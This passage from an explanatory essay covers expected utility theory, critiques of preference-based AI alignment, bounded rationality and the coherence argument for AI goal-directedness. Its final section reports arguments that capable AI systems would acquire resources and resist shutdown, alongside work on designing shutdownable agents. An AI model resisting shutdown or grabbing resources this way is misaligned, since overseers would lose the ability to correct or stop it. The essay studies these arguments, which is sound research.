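The developers of Pathfinder could ask whether a utility reflected the patient's own preferences, but they had no formula for whether those preferences were reasonable. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of rationality should include one. David Hume held that reason helps us find means to our ends but cannot choose the ends. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On this view, expected utility theory leaves out nothing that an account of rational choice should include. A Humean can still criticise a desire that rests on a false belief. Someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it contains gin has no reason to drink if it contains petrol.

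Others think an end can be irrational even when the person has all the facts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences today can satisfy all the axioms, because a utility function can give Tuesday's pain no weight. A Humean could reply that the man will regret the choice when Tuesday comes, so the fault is a conflict between his preferences at different times. Parfit thought the fault was in the preference itself, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

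The axioms may also depend on judgements about ends. The case of the man who thought it cowardly to stay at home showed that transitivity rules nothing out unless we say which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. John Broome used this argument against Humeans who accept transitivity but refuse to judge ends. The argument is strong because it applies even to someone who asks only that preferences be consistent.

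Most people are less permissive about beliefs than Humeans are about ends. A prior on which every sunrise makes the next one less likely can be coherent, but most of us would call it unreasonable. Its predictions would also keep failing, whereas no observation could show in the same way that an end was mistaken. Developers can therefore test an AI system's probabilities against what happens, but to judge its goals they have to rely on someone's view of what is worth wanting.

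### Preferences as a target for AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Many researchers avoid choosing those values by using people's preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach preferentist. It assumes that preferences adequately represent values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore satisfy the preferences of one or more people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this approach as the dominant technical paradigm in the field.

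Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a preference ranking leaves out. The information that someone prefers one film to another gives a system little basis for predicting what she will think of a third. The system also needs information that she was looking for artistic merit, and about what she counts as artistic. Making such qualities inputs to a utility function assumes that there is always some rate at which she would trade one for another. There may be no such rate for someone deciding whether to leave a democracy where she is at risk of severe poverty for a secure life without political freedom.

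Observed preferences also include things that people do not value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure, and a record of choices does not separate these from what people value. People may also adapt to oppressive conditions and stop wanting what they cannot have. A system that aims only to satisfy preferences could succeed by changing what people want. This is not a failure under expected utility theory, which does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

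In practice, developers often collect judgements rather than preferences. Human raters who train a language model usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it is what they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but even they would not necessarily think the model should do it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the data record judgements at one time, while users and their circumstances keep changing.

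Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a good assistant would help someone with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and might refuse to help an angry user hurt someone. It would still need to learn the user's preferences, but would treat them as information about how to help.

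The best reply is that this criticism applies to crude data about preferences, not to preference in the broad sense decision theorists use. A person's preferences can cover fairness, promises and the rules that AI systems should follow. If people would choose a standard after informed reflection, following it satisfies their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this when they say one could justify a veto for copyright holders as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. A system could also remain uncertain about people's utilities and keep learning about them, rather than treat today's data as final.

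This reply preserves the formal framework, but someone still has to decide what counts as good reflection, and which changes of mind are improvements and which are manipulation. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly argues that attempts to repair the preferentist approach have to bring in ethical concepts from outside it. The critics are therefore right that recorded preferences are a poor final target, although a system could still use expected utility to pursue a better one.

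Negotiated standards have a similar problem. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but objects that people with bad values may negotiate a standard that endorses those values. It proposes a minimum standard that no agreement could override. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would require an agreement to be fair, and perhaps to rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Each condition requires a judgement about what is fair or reasonable, and that judgement can't be derived from the axioms or the negotiation.

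### Using a theory that leaves the content open

Expected utility theory does not supply the options, probabilities or values, and this is an advantage. After Pathfinder, its developers built similar systems for breast, bone, skin and other tissues by applying the same decision theory to new medical knowledge. Keeping these inputs separate from the theory also helps people locate a disagreement. Two doctors who give opposite advice can find out whether they differ about the prior, the reliability of the test or the harm of treatment, and then look for evidence on that point.

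The theory can also show which inputs need the most care. In the clinic, the advice after one positive test changes when the prior passes about 1.2%, so a doctor who is sure only that the prior is between 0.5% and 3% should look for a better figure. If she were sure it was below 1%, she could stop looking. Pathfinder's developers used the same kind of check when they withheld diagnoses but kept the suggestions for further observation.

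But such a check can only vary inputs that are already in the model. It will not reveal a disease nobody listed or a treatment nobody considered, and it cannot show that a patient's interests should count if the utilities leave them out. This limit is reasonable for a theory of consistent choice. But the theory is not a complete account of how an AI system should behave, because two systems can follow it perfectly while one protects people and the other harms them.

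## Rational choice with limited computation

An agent that has its options, probabilities and utilities must still work out which option has the highest expected utility. This took a few multiplications in the clinic example, but in larger problems it can take far longer than the agent has. An essay in the online magazine Edge notes that concluding you should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes you more than a few seconds.

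### Why the rule cannot be run exactly

Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, reduce the number of probabilities a system needs, but calculating a posterior from them can still be very slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. These include many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every network.

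The reason, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, is that a belief network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose we want to make each of A, B and C true or false so that three conditions hold:

- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

We can build a network in which a fair coin makes each letter true or false, one node checks each condition, and a final node is true if all three conditions hold. Two of the eight combinations work (A and C true with B false, or B true with the others false), so the final node is true with probability 1/4. In any puzzle of this kind, that probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly calculate the probability for every network could therefore also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.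 A puzzle with 300 letters has about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. To get within some factor of the true probability, even a factor of 1,000, a program must still distinguish zero from a positive number, and therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution. A program accurate to within 10 percentage points could be used to find a solution if there is one. We use it to estimate the probability that A is true, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is above 50%, the true probability is above zero, so some solution makes A true. Otherwise, the true probability is below 100%, so some solution makes A false. We fix A at that value, then do the same for B and C.

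But inference is easy in many networks. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is manageable if each variable has few possible values and the network has a low tree-width, meaning roughly that it is close to a tree, in which only one route connects any two nodes. The early medical programs that assumed one disease and independent findings used networks of this kind. Dagum and Luby also found a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. That method does not cover the puzzle network, because the probabilities at its checking nodes are either 0 or 1.

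Cognitive scientists who think the brain is Bayesian often reply to the hardness results that it only approximates Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij answer that approximation algorithms are both fast and accurate only on some kinds of problem, and that theorists have to specify which. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations. Even finding an explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low, is NP-hard in general.

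The expected utility rule also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Savage saw this problem in his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

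One could answer that a standard of rationality can be valid even if it is impossible to meet, just as a standard of perfect health can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* contrasts theories in which human limits are irrelevant to what is rational with theories that try to accommodate those limits. Defenders of the second kind can appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Whichever view is right about ideal rationality, someone building a machine needs a standard for comparing the things the machine could actually do.

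### Satisficing

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed a simpler rule in the 1950s. Economic theory at the time, he wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, assumed a person with "a skill in computation" that lets him find the best available option. Simon's alternative, satisficing, is to set an aspiration level, consider options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it.

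Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and is as content with $16,000 as with $25,000. This need not be irrational if offers arrive one by one and he must answer each before he sees the next, because he never has to choose between those two prices and only has to decide whether the present offer is good enough.

In some cases we can calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and waiting for another costs the seller $1,250. If he has an offer of $15,000, there is a 50% chance that the next will be higher, by $2,500 on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $1,250, equal to the cost of waiting. He should take anything above $15,000 and refuse anything below it, so a satisficer with an aspiration level of $15,000 does as well as anyone can.

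This calculation requires the seller to know the range of offers and how likely each is. Simon wanted a rule for people who don't know these things, and suggested that they raise their aspirations when good options prove easy to find and lower them when they don't. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) accordingly describes a satisficer as someone who, without optimising, searches for an option that meets an aspiration level.

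Satisficing also helps when someone has several aims and no settled rate for trading one against another. For example, engineers building an image classifier may maximize its accuracy while requiring only that its running time and false-alarm rate stay below fixed limits. This spares them from deciding how much accuracy a second of running time is worth, but they still have to choose the limits, and satisficing offers little guidance on that.

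### The value of a computation

Another approach is to keep the expected utility rule and treat thinking as an act with costs and benefits. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that has to choose at once should take A and get 10. If the agent could first work out what B is worth, it would take B when the answer was 14 and A when the answer was 4. Its expected result would then be

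0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.

The computation is worth 12 − 10 = 2, so the agent should think if thinking costs less than 2.

Like evidence, a computation has value only if it might change the choice. If B were worth either 4 or 8, the agent would take A whatever it found, so even the quickest calculation would be a waste. This helps to explain how people play chess. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) observes that human players look ahead along only a few dozen lines, and that it isn't worth working out how to beat a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. Language models that can reason at length before answering face a similar trade-off between time and quality.

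The arithmetic is the same as for the doctor's second test, but a computation only reveals what follows from what the agent already knows, while the test provides new evidence. An agent that fully satisfied Savage's theory would already know what B was worth. To assign any value to thinking, we have to allow the agent to be uncertain about the results of its own calculations.

Computations, like Pathfinder's observations, may be useful only together. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B now has two parts, each worth either 0 or 6 with equal probability. If the agent works out only the first part, B will be worth 3 or 9 on average, and the agent will still prefer A, so the first calculation seems worthless. But if both parts turn out to be worth 6, which has a probability of 1/4, B is worth 12, 2 more than A. An agent that considered only the next step would never begin, while one that was prepared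 to do both calculations would gain 0.5 on average, not counting the resources the calculations use.

### Deciding how long to decide

The agent had to estimate how likely B was to be good and compare two expected values to find that thinking was worth 2. That calculation also takes time. Suppose the time spent thinking about B reduces the agent's payoff by 1.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5. If working out whether to think reduces the payoff by another 0.6, the agent would have done better to take A at once. But it could discover this only by calculating whether to work out whether to think, which would reduce the payoff further, and this regress has no natural end.

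I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, proposed type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. The definition is sensible, but an agent trying to apply it exactly to each decision would face the regress. Savage suspected that including the time and effort of thinking in his theory would lead to a paradox, though he could not prove it.

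In practice, designers stop the regress with a fixed rule at some level. For example, a chess program may search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move it has found when its time runs out. This is an anytime algorithm, meaning one that can give an answer whenever it is interrupted, and a better one if it has more time. The program does not check whether its rule for allocating time is the best one, but its designer can, and Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian based a definition of rationality on that fact.

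### Four definitions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published in 1995, compare four properties that AI researchers might aim for.

| Property | What has to be the best possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Each act, at the moment the agent performs it | Choosing takes time, so no real machine can have this property outside trivial environments |
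| Calculative rationality | The answer the program eventually gives | The answer may come too late |
| Metalevel rationality | The computations and the act, chosen together | Choosing the computations takes time too |
| Bounded optimality | The program, given the machine and its environment | Someone has to find the program |

In chess, a program that examined every line to the end of the game would be calculatively rational. It would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. Much early AI research aimed at calculative rationality. Researchers first designed a program that would be right in principle, then tried to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian doubt that this is a good starting point, because the best program for a slow machine may look nothing like the ideal one.

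A bounded-optimal program does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run, in a given class of environments. If V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility that program l achieves on machine M across the environments in **E**, weighted by their probabilities, then a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**).

Bounded optimality maximises expected utility over programs instead of acts. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest expected utility. The utility function is the designer's, and the program itself need not contain probabilities or utilities.

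The definition also avoids the regress, because every program's score already reflects the time it spends deliberating, including deliberating about deliberation. Its drawback is that it doesn't assess individual acts. A bounded-optimal chess program may play a bad move because a program that avoided it would do worse in other games. Russell concludes that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a machine with limited computation, and that we can only ask how to configure the machine so that it does best on average.

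### The best program for a mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian proved that one can construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several rules for reading codes, and slower rules are more accurate. If the next letter arrives before the sorter has dealt with the last one, the machine jams.

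Suppose one rule takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and another takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate rule it has finished running. The table shows how many letters it sorts correctly.

| Program | Next letter always comes after 6 seconds | Next letter equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
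|---|---|---|
| Fast rule only | 60% | 48% |
| Slow rule only | 90% | 45% |
| Fast rule, then slow rule | 60% | 57% |

With a known deadline, the best program is the most accurate single rule that can finish in time. Running the fast rule first would leave too little time for the slow one. With an uncertain deadline, it is better to get a rough answer first and then try to improve it. In the last cell, the letter has a 50% chance of arriving between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the fast rule has finished, and a 30% chance of arriving later. The result is therefore 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 57%.

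These programs are the best only among sequences of the available rules. To get results that apply more widely, Russell and Subramanian borrowed an idea from the study of algorithms, where computer scientists usually ignore constant-factor differences in speed. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some number k, its worst result on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine, in all environments above a certain level of complexity. Such a program needs only faster hardware to match the best one in those environments, but the property means little if k is enormous.

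They also showed how to build a program that has this property whatever the time pressure. This universal program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. Suppose the best program for the actual situation would act after 5 seconds. The universal program finishes its first four stages in 15 seconds, and its answer is at least as good because the fourth stage had 8 seconds to find it. On a machine four times as fast, the four stages take under 4 seconds, which is less than the 5 seconds the best program would take. The general result requires a machine four times as fast, on top of any extra speed that the separate stages need.

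The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If something signals the deadline, it can stop then. If time costs money, as when a taxi is waiting, its designer has to set a level of quality at which it should act, which Russell and Subramanian call an aspiration level. Here, a program they proved to be nearly optimal uses a version of satisficing.

### What bounded optimality leaves open

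A best program exists, but it is hard to find. The number of different programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian describe one way to find a good program by learning. The resulting program is nearly optimal if every learned rule is nearly as good as the best rule with the same running time and the machine's estimates of the rules' accuracy are nearly right. However, this learning takes place outside the agent, so the time it takes does not count against the agent. When a machine has to improve its own program while it works, that time does count. Russell and Subramanian leave open how bounded optimality applies to such an agent.

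The designer also has to specify which environments the machine will face and how likely each is. These probabilities act as a prior. The definition supplies neither the probabilities nor the utility function, and if the designer gets either wrong, the program will be optimal for the wrong problem. For example, the mail sorter that does best when letters arrive regularly sorts only 45% of them correctly when they arrive at random.

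Bounded optimality is still the better standard for comparing designs, because some machine can meet it. But except in very simple cases, nobody can prove that a particular program meets it. Engineers can usually show only that one program beats the others they have tried.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their method resource-rational analysis. The researcher first describes the problem a mental process solves and the environment in which people face it. She then lists the procedures the brain could run, estimates how much time and computation each would take, and works out which has the highest expected utility after a deduction for those resources. She compares this procedure with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two differ.

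One application is to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to their first guess. Suppose someone's first guess is wrong by 40 points, each adjustment halves the remaining error, each point of error costs her 1 cent, and each adjustment takes effort worth 3 cents to her. After three adjustments, the error is 5 points. A fourth would save only 2.5 cents, so she should stop. Her estimate is still biased towards her first guess, but reducing the bias further isn't worth the effort. If errors cost twice as much, she should make a fourth adjustment and stop at 2.5 points.

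The model therefore predicts that the bias will shrink when the penalty for errors increases and grow when the penalty for taking time increases. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the two penalties separately in experiments published in 2018 and found both effects.

Critics object that a researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs, the procedures and the environment could make any behaviour look optimal. In this example, stopping after one adjustment is best if each adjustment costs between 10 and 20 cents, and stopping after two is best if each costs between 5 and 10. Someone who observed only where people stop could always find a cost that fits. Russell similarly says that attempts to reinterpret human irrationality as bounded optimality can succeed "if you make enough assumptions". Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar difficulty in separating a person's values from her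 errors.

The charge is fair when a researcher fits the costs to the behaviour she wants to explain. It is weaker when she measures the costs separately or predicts how behaviour will change when they do, as in the anchoring experiments. Even a successful prediction is limited evidence that people are rational, because the procedure is only the best of those the researcher considered. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, regards the claim that the brain is rational given its resources as a retreat from the claim that it is rational. He also rejects the defence that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, because he thinks it relies on too loose a notion of approximation.

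### Comparing plans of different scope

In *Against Optimality*, John Pollock, a philosopher who also designed AI systems, argues that an agent with many aims cannot choose plans simply by comparing their expected values. He first explains why judging acts one at a time isn't enough. In his example, someone with a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both loads at once may have the highest expected value of any single trip, even though it could damage the truck's springs. If there is time for two trips, taking one load on each may be better, but she will see this only if she evaluates the two trips together.

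The obvious rule, choosing the plan with the highest expected value, may fail because one can almost always improve a plan by adding to it. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivery to the first office has an expected value of 8 and delivery to the second has 7, so the robot should choose the first. Now suppose it could also recharge its battery, which is worth 5. Delivering to the second office and recharging is worth 12, more than only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 13, but adding another useful errand to the second plan could make that plan better again. There may therefore be no best plan, in which case a robot that accepts only the best plan would never adopt one.

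The problem would disappear if the robot compared plans that covered everything it might ever do. Pollock accepts that such plans can have well-defined expected values, but no realistic agent could construct one. An agent that considered just 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for about 10⁹⁰ situations, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

An agent often doesn't need to consider all those situations. In another of Pollock's examples, a table holds 300 blocks, and pushing a block's button makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100, and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm fails to lift a greasy block nine times out of ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it may pay $1 to see which blocks remain. A full list of what to do in every state of knowledge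 would need more than 10⁷⁴⁰ entries, yet people quickly see that they should push each button once and never look. A block that the arm has failed to lift must be greasy, so the arm is always more likely to remove an untried one.

Pollock proposes that an agent combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan", and judge a new plan by its effect on the whole. If the robot already intends to recharge its battery, it compares two combined plans. Delivering to the first office and then recharging scores 13, while delivering to the second and then recharging scores 12, so it chooses the first office. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan of 300 instructions, which is large but manageable.

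This is a good answer to the problem of unequal scope, but the agent still prefers the master plan with the higher expected value and gives up only the search for the best possible plan. Pollock's argument therefore counts against applying the rule to fragments of a life as if each were complete, which is the mistake Savage warned about when he restricted his theory to small worlds.

### Settled intentions

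In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a further reason for having plans. Someone with limited time can't reconsider everything at every moment, so she settles some questions and treats them as fixed when she considers others. If she has decided to fly to a conference on Tuesday, she only needs to consider flights and hotels that fit, and can ignore an invitation to lunch at home that day. If she has ten choices to make, with three options each, there are 59,049 combinations to compare. If she settles the choices one at a time, she considers only 30 options.

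She may miss the best combination, and she may also keep to a plan she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it. Bratman accepts this, and thinks we should judge her habits of reconsidering by how well they serve her over time, not by whether each result is the best. Reconsidering too often wastes time, but an agent that never reconsiders will keep to plans that can no longer work, such as catching a flight that has been cancelled.

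In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the trade-off between keeping to a plan and stopping to reconsider it, using simulated agents that collected points in a changing grid world. Agents that reconsidered often did better than agents that kept to their plans when the world changed fast, but worse when it changed slowly.

Bratman's argument gives some support to the resolute agent who avoided Gustafsson's money pumps by keeping to a plan, because it explains why an agent should often not reopen a question. But in the Allais case, the agent knows what she was offered and already prefers to swap, so keeping to her plan saves her no thought, and she needs a different reason to refuse the swap.

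### Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

An agent with limited computation needs reasonable probabilities for claims it hasn't had time to prove or refute. The laws of probability do not provide them, as the example of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. One old proposal, from Good, is to imagine an accomplice who knows the answer but tells you only part of what he knows, so that you can be uncertain about him instead of about mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this changes what the uncertainty is about.

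Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a replacement standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the agent sets a price, from $0 to $1, for a share in each mathematical statement, and a share in a true statement is worth $1. A trader is any quickly computable strategy for buying and selling shares. The agent meets their standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

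This weakens the Dutch book test in a way that suits limited agents. An incoherent agent passes as long as nobody can find and exploit its mistakes quickly. For example, an agent might sell shares that each pay $1 if a particular far-off digit of π is 7. If it kept charging 5 cents a share, a trader could buy them all and make unlimited profits, because about one digit in ten is a 7. If no quick method can predict the digits better than that, the agent's prices will settle at about 10 cents. A logically omniscient agent would have to price each share at either $0 or $1.

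The agent can also learn to trust statements before it has proofs of them. Suppose a short program writes out an endless list of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. A trader who bought a share in each would make unlimited profits unless the prices approached $1, so the agent's probabilities for the theorems must approach 1, even if each proof would take years to find. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet their standard. The program simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit.

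That program is much too slow to use. The guarantees also concern only what happens eventually, so the agent may be badly wrong about any particular statement today. Logical induction is a theory of belief and does not explain how the agent should act.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address choice directly in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of decisions and sees only the reward from the option it takes. A hypothesis is a quickly computable rule that recommends an option and predicts its reward. In the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts more reward than the agent expects to get, and may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards fall short of its predictions.

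Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts that it will pay $1 every time. Tests soon show that the ticket pays about 10 cents on average, so the agent can reject this hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average payout of 10 cents. This prediction holds up, and the agent learns to take the ticket without computing any digits. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents come to value lotteries of this kind at their average reward.

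The theory also covers decisions in which other agents predict what the agent will do, as in Newcomb's problem and many games. Assuming logical omniscience in these cases can lead to contradictions, because the agent would have to know its own choice before making it. The theory avoids this assumption by judging a hypothesis only on whether following it has earned the rewards it predicted.

Like logical induction, this theory gives no guarantee about any single decision. It also requires the agent to keep testing every promising hypothesis, although the tests can become rare. If one bad choice could do permanent harm, an agent that tests hypotheses by acting on them runs the same risk as the exploring versions of AIXI.

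## Whether capable AI systems must maximise expected utility

No real machine can follow the expected utility rule exactly, but many AI safety researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable one would come close, whatever its designers intended. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, like the coffee drinker who paid a cent to end up with the cup she started with, and that capable AI systems will avoid such strategies. If both premises are true, capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, or at least act as if they did.

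Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2007 and 2008. He claimed that a system with inconsistent preferences would waste resources, so a system that could modify itself would turn its goals into a utility function and then protect that function from change. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and hard to achieve once the system is switched off. If the argument works, we can expect capable systems to acquire resources and resist shutdown, even if we know little about how they are built.

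Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form on Arbital. In one of his examples, a hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If the administrator pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could switch and save two more lives with $900,000 left over. To rule out every improvement of this kind, he must spend as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he has no price in mind. The only exceptions are options too large for his remaining budget.

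Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that people might be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so it would still look coherent to us.

### Whether any theorem supports the first premise

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise, although writers on AI safety had cited several. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms and do not involve losses. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments concern beliefs, and an agent with coherent beliefs can still have preferences that fit no utility function. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can already rank the outcomes in each state. Every outcome in the clinic example already had a utility, so we could show that one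 treatment rule was dominated. Omohundro claimed to derive the whole theory from avoiding losses, but Thornley points out that he overlooked completeness.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that any informal statement of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem implies that it must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley answered that these assumptions are too important to leave out, because much of the question is whether advanced AI will satisfy them.

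Yudkowsky replied that a money-pump argument can support completeness too, because an agent with no preference between two goods should not object to swapping them. But such an agent can avoid being money-pumped by refusing any option worse than one it has already passed up.

A better reply is that an agent with this policy looks much like an expected utility maximiser. Suppose it has no preference between a picnic and bowling, gives up the picnic for bowling, and then refuses to swap bowling for a picnic with a higher tram fare. Someone who preferred bowling would have made the same choices. In any one series of trades, the agent behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and stuck to it.

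The difference can still matter for safety, and Thornley hopes to use it to build systems that let people shut them down. An agent that preferred to keep running would accept some loss to prevent a shutdown, and an indifferent agent would prevent one for a small gain. If the agent instead had a gap in its preferences between running and being shut down, a small gain would not give it a reason to resist. This plan depends on the gap lasting, and Wentworth's argument that agents have reason to complete their preferences gives some cause to doubt that it would.

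Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a different fault in the first premise. He treats preferences simply as dispositions to choose, and suspects that the money pump for completeness works on that reading. But he notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose a system would not accept any risk, however small, of a particular disaster to gain a penny. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. This may seem excessive, but the system gets something it values for each penny, so it does not face a sure loss.

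A capable system might well have such preferences. If its designers told it to count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Someone could then ask it for £100 to prevent such a disaster. But that person would probably be lying, and the system could look for a better way to spend the £100 on the same aim.

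Bales thinks formal models of AI can still be useful despite this. Researchers could drop continuity and use a model in which some values take absolute priority over others, or they could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. Either way, the original argument still fails, because it was meant to derive every axiom from the need to avoid exploitation.

### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

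The case for the second premise is that people work hard to make AI systems capable. Developers improve their designs, drop weaker systems, and use AI to help train more AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should tend to remove that fault.

Bales accepts some tendency towards consistency but doubts that it removes every inconsistency. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Since companies keep using majority votes, either these cycles seldom do much harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

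Inconsistent preferences do little harm unless a system happens to face choices where they lead to a loss, or another agent arranges such choices. Someone who wanted to exploit the system could also lie, make threats, or profit from knowing more about the market, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that developers could spend on something else. If a cycle in a trading system's preferences loses $1 a day, and finding and removing it would cost $10,000, the repair would take about 27 years to pay for itself. The developers might gain much more by spending that money on teaching the system more about the stock market.

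A system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to keep its preferences unchanged. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could remove the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C. The original system, which prefers C to A, would see this as paying for a worse result.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He thinks a weaker premise is plausible, namely that development moves systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. This premise is less useful for predicting what a system will do in unfamiliar situations, where that effect has been weakest.

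### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might predict nothing. Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an act, and define

u(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the agent does, it gets the highest possible utility at every step, even if it is a robot that only twitches on the floor.

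Describing outcomes more finely can also make it reasonable to pay to trade in a circle, just as it removed the cycle for the man who thought it cowardly to stay at home. Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent may want a different food at each step. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where he started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited him.

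We could rule out these excuses by requiring utility to depend only on the final state of the world. The agent with the apple would then have wasted three pennies. But this is an extra assumption, and it is false of many people. Someone who values keeping promises, for example, cares about both the result and how it came about.

Shah concludes that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, by which he means roughly behaviour that we would naturally describe as pursuing a goal. He thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but that the reason to expect this must be something other than coherence.

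Bales agrees that we can learn nothing from the conclusion until we limit the utility functions and probabilities a system might have. A system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, at any time or place, has a reason to acquire computers and keep itself running. The twitching robot also maximises a utility function, but it has no such reason.

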